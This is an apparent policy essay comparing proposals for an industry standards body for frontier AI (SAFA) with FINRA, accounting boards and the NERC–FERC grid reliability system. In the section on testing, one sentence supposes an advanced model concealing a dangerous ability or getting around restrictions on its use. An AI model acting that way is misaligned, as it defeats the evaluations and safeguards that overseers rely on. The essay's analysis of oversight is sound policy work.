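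Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a similar call for regulation about a month earlier, as SiliconANGLE noted, but wanted the government to have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his preferred regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration. The regulator would be a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

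The choice between Amodei's agency and Hassabis's standards body matters most in the early years. If testers found in the first month that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Amodei's agency could forbid the release, while Hassabis's body could only ask the developer to wait. But Congress would have to create the agency, and a voluntary body could start as soon as the companies agreed. Hassabis hoped to have one running before the end of the year.

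Hassabis's compulsory phase would also need a new law. The SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them, and a federal energy regulator supervises the electricity industry's standards body, though Kahn mistakenly says the SEC is the only agency with such authority. Neither agency has a mandate to license AI models. Congress could not simply hand the decision to a private body either. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private organisation cannot drive a company out of its industry without government review. A standards body that could keep a model off the American market would face the same objection.

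### How the government dropped out

The proposal had wide support at first. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version for the White House in which the SEC would supervise the body.

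The administration drafted an executive order but did not issue it. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

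On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). People familiar with the plan said that SAFA would:

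- support testing by third parties before a developer releases a model
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for the people who audit models and developers
- decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment.

The working group had also not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, how to divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or how a company would become a member. CAISI already does some model testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most open-source developers, though later rounds might if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026) adds, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic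 plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming the body's chief executive. Other names under discussion included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and also advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano are well qualified, but their presence on the list also shows how few people can do this work. METR already reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and if Barnes also advised the body that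 sets auditors' qualifications, she would be helping to write the rules for her own organisation.

By early December there was no public sign that the companies had launched SAFA, although their target date had not passed. In late September they had joined a separate arrangement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The commitment had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after the companies met its AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

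According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government is therefore involved again, but as a party to a promise, without the SEC's power to approve rules or hear appeals.

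### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the plan for SAFA as it stood in September.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who serve the public | Voluntary, then compulsory for frontier models | Undecided, but no law requires it |
| Money | Mostly members' fees | Mostly from industry | Presumably from its members |
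| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, details open | No public authority |
| Access to members' records or models | Compulsory | Voluntary, then a condition of sale | At each developer's discretion |
| Penalties | Fines, bars and expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, in the second phase | None announced |
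| Appeals | SEC, then the courts | Not specified | Not specified |

SAFA's founders could copy FINRA's board and funding, but they could not give SAFA FINRA's power to compel companies to comply. A broker that defies FINRA risks losing its whole business. But if SAFA's testers recommended a three-month delay for a model that would earn its developer $2 billion in that time, the developer could release it anyway, resign from SAFA and suffer only bad publicity. The members could write penalties into a contract, which a court might enforce, but a company that expected to need an exception would have good reason not to sign, and SAFA could not force it to. Nor could SAFA force foreign developers to join. In July China's Moonshot released a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has no obvious reason to submit its next one to a group of American rivals.

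SAFA's members would also have less protection from antitrust law. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private wire connections with two Texas securities dealers without explanation. The exchange was open to an antitrust claim because the SEC had no power to review the order. In 1975 the court allowed the exchange to fix brokers' commissions because the SEC could review the rates and did. Competitors can often write technical standards together lawfully. But if SAFA coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis wanted a standards body to be able to do, its members would be agreeing to withhold products from the market without any agency's authorisation. Government supervision would therefore make SAFA both more accountable and more useful in an emergency.

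SAFA's standards might still gain legal effect. A body that sets auditors' qualifications would be an obvious source of the auditing standards that Illinois left undefined, and what it publishes could count as industry best practice in California. SAFA's standards could thus become de facto regulation without any official's approval, whereas the SEC reviews FINRA's rules.

There is still a case for going ahead, because auditors need agreed qualifications and incident reports in a common format would let researchers compare developers. Congress may take years to set either standard. The nuclear utilities founded their institute, INPO, without waiting for Congress, but a federal regulator could already shut their plants. SAFA's founders would be creating an industry body before such a regulator exists, and they would have less reason to press for one once they could point to their own body.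 A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

### Cohere, Meta and the charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American AI companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

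The charge is plausible because the founders would gain if the standards raised their rivals' costs. The three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complicated certification, as Axios points out, and a start-up does not. Gomez may be right about who should write the rules, but Cohere has its own interest in the matter. Its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so it would probably have to spend more than Anthropic to meet a strict standard.

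Hassabis's exemption for less capable models answers part of the complaint, since a company below the threshold would pay nothing. But the companies above the threshold would write the rules, and a smaller developer that later caught up would have to meet standards it hadn't helped write. Some people in the industry worry about this for open-source developers in particular. SAFA could give smaller companies a vote before they reach the threshold and publish its reasons for rejecting cheaper tests. If the founders refused both, the complaint would be much stronger.

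Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta later signed the White House commitment, so it evidently does not object to every promise about safety. It may have disliked a body that its competitors designed, or one that could eventually keep a model off the market. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and would lose business in a coordinated slowdown. If The Information's account is right, opposition from Meta and Nvidia helped remove the government from the plan, while their competitors' project continued. The lobbying against the executive order therefore deserves as much scrutiny for regulatory capture as the motives of SAFA's founders.

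### Five questions about the design

While the White House was still considering a supervised body, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by three former officials and policy researchers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy thought that a FINRA-style organisation reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but that its designers still had to solve problems with its independence, national security, legitimacy, access to models and talent, and methods of measurement. Most of these problems are harder to solve without SEC oversight.

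On independence, they compare industry funding to how credit-rating agencies earned money before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they created, and a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Developers couldn't shop around in this way for SAFA's own tests, because SAFA would be the only standards body. But they could shop around among its certified auditors if each developer could choose its own. SAFA could avoid this by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees itself.

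FINRA's majority of public governors is a partial safeguard. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. They would rather divide the work. Only neutral funders, and no AI companies, would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This answers Hassabis's argument for industry funding quite well, because large-scale testing takes a lot of computing power, but writing a specification mainly takes people, and a foundation or a government could afford to pay them.

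Unlike FINRA, a standards body for frontier AI would have to deal with national security, because the models it tests could explain how to make a weapon. Its early access to every leading developer's models would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its findings might need to be secret. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances to pass on intelligence that would improve the tests, without letting the government write the tests. SAFA would need the government's help to arrange this, since only the government can grant clearances.

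Developers now let outsiders test their models one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse. The article proposes multi-year agreements that tie a company's money to access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either one. SAFA's members could sign such agreements without any new law, and their willingness to sign would be a good early sign of how serious they are. Finding testers would be harder, because most people with the right skills work for the companies.

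The standards body's legitimacy depends on people outside the industry. Allied governments may not accept a body run by American industry as a judge of international standards, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups from the start.

The plan's advice on measurement is more doubtful. Benchmarks go out of date and models change after testing, so the plan recommends continuous monitoring and certifying a developer's processes instead of a model's score on a particular day. The chemical industry's auditors also certified management systems, with no detectable benefit. Continuous monitoring could avoid that result if it recorded what the models did, such as how often their safeguards failed, and if SAFA published the figures.

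### Standards without a presidential regulator

A supervising agency could fall under the president's control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Just after Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Gadinis (2026) concluded in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that a new regulator would depend on officials whom the president could dismiss at will. The objection applies to Amodei's agency and to a FINRA for AI, whose supervisors the president could also dismiss.

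Gadinis would build on developers' existing frameworks, but objects that nobody independent checks whether developers follow them. Gadinis therefore wants a written standard and auditors to check each developer against it, and takes accounting as the precedent. The accounting profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, and for 25 years it was "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, independent of the firms that funded it. Board members gave up their jobs at those firms, worked full-time and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

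This is a better model for SAFA than FINRA is in one respect, because it would give governments a check on who writes the standards without giving a president control over their content. But the accountants reformed their standards body because they needed recognition from the SEC, which could withhold it. AI developers do not yet need anyone's recognition for their standards, so a government that wanted the same influence would have to offer something in return, such as a presumption that a certified developer had met its legal duties. The accountants also took 28 years to make their board independent, which is far too long for a technology whose developers expect it to match human abilities within a few years.

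Independent standards alone did not make financial audits reliable. American accounting firms reviewed one another's work until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and the telecommunications company WorldCom followed in 2002. Auditors had approved misleading accounts at both. Congress then created a separate board, under the SEC, to inspect the auditors. Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but those auditors will begin with no independent standard to apply and no one to inspect their work.

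## Whether the lessons of older industries carry over to AI

The case for building AI law on developers' frameworks rests partly on an analogy with older industries:

1. In some fields, guides that an industry wrote have worked tolerably well as a basis for regulation.
2. AI developers' safety frameworks resemble those guides in the respects that made them work.
3. So the frameworks can serve as a basis for regulating AI.

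The first premise is true but does not prove much. Regulators have recommended GAMP for two decades, and American nuclear plants became much more reliable while their operators inspected one another. But the offshore drilling industry's own rules and the chemical industry's pollution code worked badly, and someone who compares AI with drilling can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. The argument therefore depends on the second premise. GAMP is a favorable case for testing that premise, because it covers software and has been endorsed by regulators in several countries.

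### Whether the law came first

FDA inspectors were already recording companies' failures to control their computers when the British forum began work on GAMP. The drug makers had a legal duty and wanted to know how to meet it. If their guide had called one quick test enough, inspectors could have ignored it, and a court could still have closed a factory. AI developers, by contrast, wrote their frameworks before any law required them to, and legislators in California and New York then built their acts around that kind of document. The developers therefore had a large part in deciding what the law requires them to address, as well as how they address it.

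A law that comes after an industry has written its own rules can still work if it sets a goal of its own, against which officials can judge the industry's text. American electricity companies began writing voluntary rules for the power grid in the 1960s. Congress made such rules compulsory only in 2005, but it also gave a federal commission the power to reject them. The EU's AI Act sets a goal by requiring the developer of a powerful model to assess and reduce systemic risks, while California's SB 53 mostly lists topics for developers to address.

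### Many authors or a few rivals

Drug makers, software suppliers, consultants and regulators all eventually helped with GAMP, and they wanted different things. A drug maker wanted its suppliers to test thoroughly, because it would have to answer to the inspector for their mistakes. A supplier wanted to sell the same product to many customers without endless audits. By contrast, California's law covers perhaps five to eight companies, all on the same side of the main issue of how much testing to require before a release. Each also loses sales if it delays a release while the others don't.

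Small groups can write good standards, as the nuclear operators' institute has done. But a nuclear utility gains little by restarting its reactor a month before a utility in another state, whereas an AI developer can win customers by releasing a model a month early.

Large customers could supply some of the missing opposition. A bank that buys an AI agent wants it to be honest and follow instructions, and can demand evidence of this in the contract. The bank has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

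Review is easier in AI because there are so few developers. Officials could read eight safety frameworks closely, whereas they could never approve a validation plan for every computer in every drug factory.

### Tests without an answer key

A tester who types 95.0 into a laboratory system knows beforehand whether the system should accept it, but nobody has a comparable answer when testing whether a language model would significantly help a novice make a weapon. The testers have to choose the tasks, the novices and how much help is too much, and two competent teams may choose differently. Stelling and colleagues point out that an advanced model might conceal a dangerous ability or get around restrictions on its use, which is not a problem with a laboratory database.

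Europe's drug regulators have met this difficulty in their own field. Despite decades of experience with validation, they excluded language models from critical uses in their draft annex on AI. They may still relax the exclusion. They also had less reason to look for a way to test language models, because factories can use simpler software instead. Even so, the draft is a reason not to assume that GAMP's methods will carry over to AI.

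The main reply is that people outside the companies are learning to do the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, the American government's CAISI and independent evaluators such as METR all test models. METR could tell from Anthropic's private figures how close the company was to its own threshold. Drug software had no settled testing method in 1991 either, and GAMP worked one out with regulators over the following decade.

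This reply is partly right, and it will become stronger if the institutes keep growing. For now, there are few outsiders, and independent evaluators depend on the developers for access. METR, for example, had to let Anthropic redact its report, whereas an FDA inspector does not negotiate with a drug maker over what the agency may publish.

### Learning from accidents

Older industries improved their safety practices largely by learning from accidents. Nuclear utilities founded their institute after Three Mile Island, and Congress gave the electricity rules legal force after a huge blackout. Stelling and colleagues argue that this approach may not be enough for frontier AI, because some possible harms are irreversible or global, and developers have to prepare for abilities no model has yet shown.

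Several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, five years would still pass without one about 95% of the time, compared with about 99.5% if the chance were 0.1% a year. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone detect a tenfold difference in risk.

People can learn from smaller incidents before a catastrophe happens. For example, an incident during a test led OpenAI to pause a training run. But a near miss helps only if someone with authority acts on it. In offshore drilling, evidence of the danger was available for years before the regulator made its safety rule compulsory. For the most severe risks, officials therefore have good reason to judge a developer's safeguards before a release.

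### A thought experiment: the guide disappears

An industry's text is a convenience if the regulator could still say what the law requires after the industry withdrew the text and nobody could use it. Otherwise, the industry is supplying the substance of the law.

If ISPE withdrew GAMP, companies would lose a ready-made method and might take longer to agree with inspectors on how much testing was enough, but their duty would be the same. European inspectors would still have Annex 11, and American inspectors would still have the 1978 regulation and the FDA's guidance on validating software. An inspector could still tell a company to write down what its system must do, test the system and keep the evidence. Some of the detail would also survive, because PIC/S reprinted an old version of GAMP's software categories.

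Now suppose that every AI developer withdrew its safety framework.

| Law | What officials could still require | What they would have no standard for |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A new framework on the ten listed topics, and incident reports | Which safeguards are enough |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with more detail about each topic | Which safeguards are enough |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | A new framework and a yearly audit | What the auditor should measure the safeguards against |
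| EU, AI Act | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, including the four named in the code of practice | How much risk is acceptable, which the code leaves to the developer |

The Commission would be in the best position, because even if its code disappeared too, leaving only the act's brief duties, it could still evaluate a model itself and demand safeguards. California's Attorney General could insist that each developer write something under every heading, but could do little if the new text were weaker than the old.

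The experiment tests whether a regulator can manage without the industry's text, not whether the regulator's own rules are good. A regulator can also safely rely on a private text if it has adopted a particular edition. Philadelphia's building code remains law even when ASTM replaces the standards behind it. The American AI laws lack that protection, because a developer changes what it has to comply with when it rewrites its framework.

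### Rules that firms write and officials approve

One remedy is enforced self-regulation, in which a government agency must approve a company's own rules before they take effect. *Enforced Self-Regulation*, by the criminologist Braithwaite (1982), sets out how this could work. Outside groups can comment on the rules before the agency approves them. The company pays for its own compliance staff, who must tell the agency if managers overrule them, and the agency checks the staff's work.

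Braithwaite pointed to partial versions of this in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals, and did not see it as a radical departure. A revised version of the article became a chapter in Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

Developers would gain much less by promising little if an official had to approve their frameworks. If Birch, the vaguer of the two imaginary developers, promised only to "consider" outside testing, the official could send that sentence back and ask which tests Birch meant, who would run them and what result would delay a release.

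The arrangement has well-known weaknesses. Reading every company's rules is expensive, though much less so for eight companies than for thousands. Officials may approve rules they don't understand, and compliance staff depend on the company for their careers. An agency that deals with the same few firms for years may also come to share their views.

To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups regulatory powers of their own. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they did not take the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" seriously enough. The objection is fair, since a campaign group also has donors to please and may not speak for the public. But a third party with different interests would at least make it harder for a company and an official to make a quiet deal. Braithwaite (2005) later argued more broadly that state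 regulators should check industry's use of its power, and that campaigners and social movements should check both regulators and industry. Campaigners can read the AI frameworks that California requires, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

### A fair committee

When several companies write a text together, the committee's procedure also matters. The US government's Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, lists five attributes a proper standards body should have: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus.

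The circular applies to federal agencies, so a standards body that ignores these attributes breaks no rule. But an agency deciding whether to use a standard should consider how closely the body followed the attributes, how well the standard protects the public, whether small companies can comply, and whether fees keep people off the committee. The agency may decline a standard that would not meet its needs, even if the body followed the procedure perfectly.

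The circular also advises that methods of measurement usually need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. The same distinction would be a sensible way to divide the work on AI. Developers could lead in describing how to measure the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter. Deciding how large a share is acceptable is a judgement about other people's safety, so officials should examine it much more closely.

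American antitrust law gives rivals a further reason to run a fair committee. Under a 2004 act, a standards body can avoid "per se" liability, in which a court condemns an agreement without weighing its effects, only if its procedures have the same five attributes. When the testing company NSS sued AMTSO, which writes standards for testing anti-malware software, AMTSO argued that the act protected it. According to Competition Policy International (2019), the Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss the per se claims, because whether AMTSO qualified was a question of fact. SAFA, the body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would have trouble showing that it was balanced if those three companies kept all the votes.

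### The power grid after 2003

The American system for keeping the power grid stable has been running for about 20 years and combines official approval with a committee on which many interests vote. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes it in detail. First and Faugust are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises the system, so they know it well but may favor their employer.

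The electricity industry formed a reliability council in 1968, after a blackout in 1965, and relied on peer pressure to get companies to follow its voluntary standards. By 1997 one of the council's own panels had concluded that the standards should be mandatory, but Congress passed none of the bills that followed. In August 2003 overgrown trees, inadequate monitoring tools and poor training contributed to a blackout that affected more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that violations of the voluntary standards had contributed directly to it.

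Under the 2005 act, the council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts the standards, and industry and other interested groups vote on them. FERC then approves each standard or returns it. FERC cannot write the text itself, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem by a deadline. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but must not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. Companies that break an approved standard face penalties. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout. California's maximum for one violation of its AI law is $1 million.

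FERC reviewed NERC's standards strictly from the start. It had warned NERC not to offer compromises based on the "lowest common denominator", the phrase that oil industry officials later used for the American Petroleum Institute's standards. NERC submitted 107 standards in the first round. FERC approved 83 and held back the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. Although the industry had been refining its voluntary criteria for almost 40 years, FERC ordered changes to 56 of the 83 standards it approved.

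### Delays and a missed warning

NERC was slow to make the corrections. It had expected to finish most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15, but the average was 21.7 months. After three years it had dealt with only about 15% of the changes FERC had ordered in the first round.

Part of the trouble was that a draft standard normally needs a two-thirds majority, and many of the voters work for companies that will have to obey it. In 2010 FERC found that this process had prevented NERC from fully carrying out an order to change its standard on the ratings of grid equipment. FERC made NERC revise its rules so that NERC's board could step in when a vote blocked an order. The board first used that power in 2024, after voters had repeatedly rejected a standard on how solar, wind and battery plants should behave during disturbances.

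The worst delay was in setting a standard for cold weather. After a freeze disrupted power supplies in the Southwest in 2011, NERC started work on one, but dropped it when one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority. It offered voluntary guidelines instead. More cold spells followed in 2014 and 2018. In 2019 a third of the generating companies in one survey still had no provisions for winter. In February 2021 a freeze in Texas led to the largest deliberate power cuts in American history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June.

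First and Faugust call NERC's decision to drop the project perhaps one of its "most regrettable missteps". But FERC could have ordered a standard at any time after 2011, so its officials share the blame. The power to demand better rules does little good if the regulator relies on the industry to notice the danger. An earlier standard might not have prevented the disaster, but it would have given the industry several more winters to prepare.

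The record is better on the problems that caused the 2003 blackout. Trees have still brought down power lines, but since Congress made the rules mandatory, no such failure has spread across the grid as one did in 2003. First and Faugust concede that this could be luck. The two major cascading blackouts since, in 2008 and 2011, began with human error, and in both, operators did not know enough about what was happening on their systems.

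NERC has also struggled to get people to take part. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), membership of the group that votes on standards fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and the two sections for electricity users were "chronically undersubscribed". Even when balanced rules reserve a place for consumers, somebody has to pay an expert to represent them.

### A deadline for data centres

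NERC has been trying to work faster. It no longer has to keep its accreditation from the American National Standards Institute, which oversees formal consensus procedures, and in February 2026 its board accepted plans for simpler voting and a quicker path for urgent projects (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*).

AI has created urgent work for this system, because data centres have caused or contributed to several disturbances on the grid. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to submit a first set of rules for data centres. NERC had already planned to finish by then, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

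The draft passed its final ballot by mid-October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). It would apply to computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to high-voltage lines. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal in November, about eight months after a committee authorised the work. FERC still has to approve it, and NERC has left further rules for 2027. Still, eight months is much shorter than the old average, which suggests an industry can write rules quickly when it accepts that there is a problem and an official has set a deadline.

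### Which of these safeguards AI has

The EU has the most of them. Independent experts wrote its code, and the Commission can reject a developer's approach. But developers don't need to wait for approval, so the Commission has to find weak frameworks and object to them.

The American states rely on disclosure, and Illinois will add yearly audits from 2028. No state official can return a weak framework or order a developer to add a missing safeguard, the way FERC can order a missing standard. The rules about balance and appeals do not help either, because each developer writes its framework alone.

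SAFA's founders could adopt all five federal attributes without waiting for Congress. They could give votes to universities, customers and smaller developers, publish drafts and objections, and let an outsider hear appeals. But they could not give a supervisor the legal power to reject the result.

Congress or a state could add that supervisor without first learning to write the technical rules itself. Before 2005, FERC had mainly regulated energy markets. According to First and Faugust, FERC took about 18 months to set up a reliability office, write its procedures, certify NERC and approve the first 83 standards. An AI regulator would oversee fewer companies but be much harder to staff. FERC could hire people who had spent their careers running power grids, while the first AI safety framework is only three years old.
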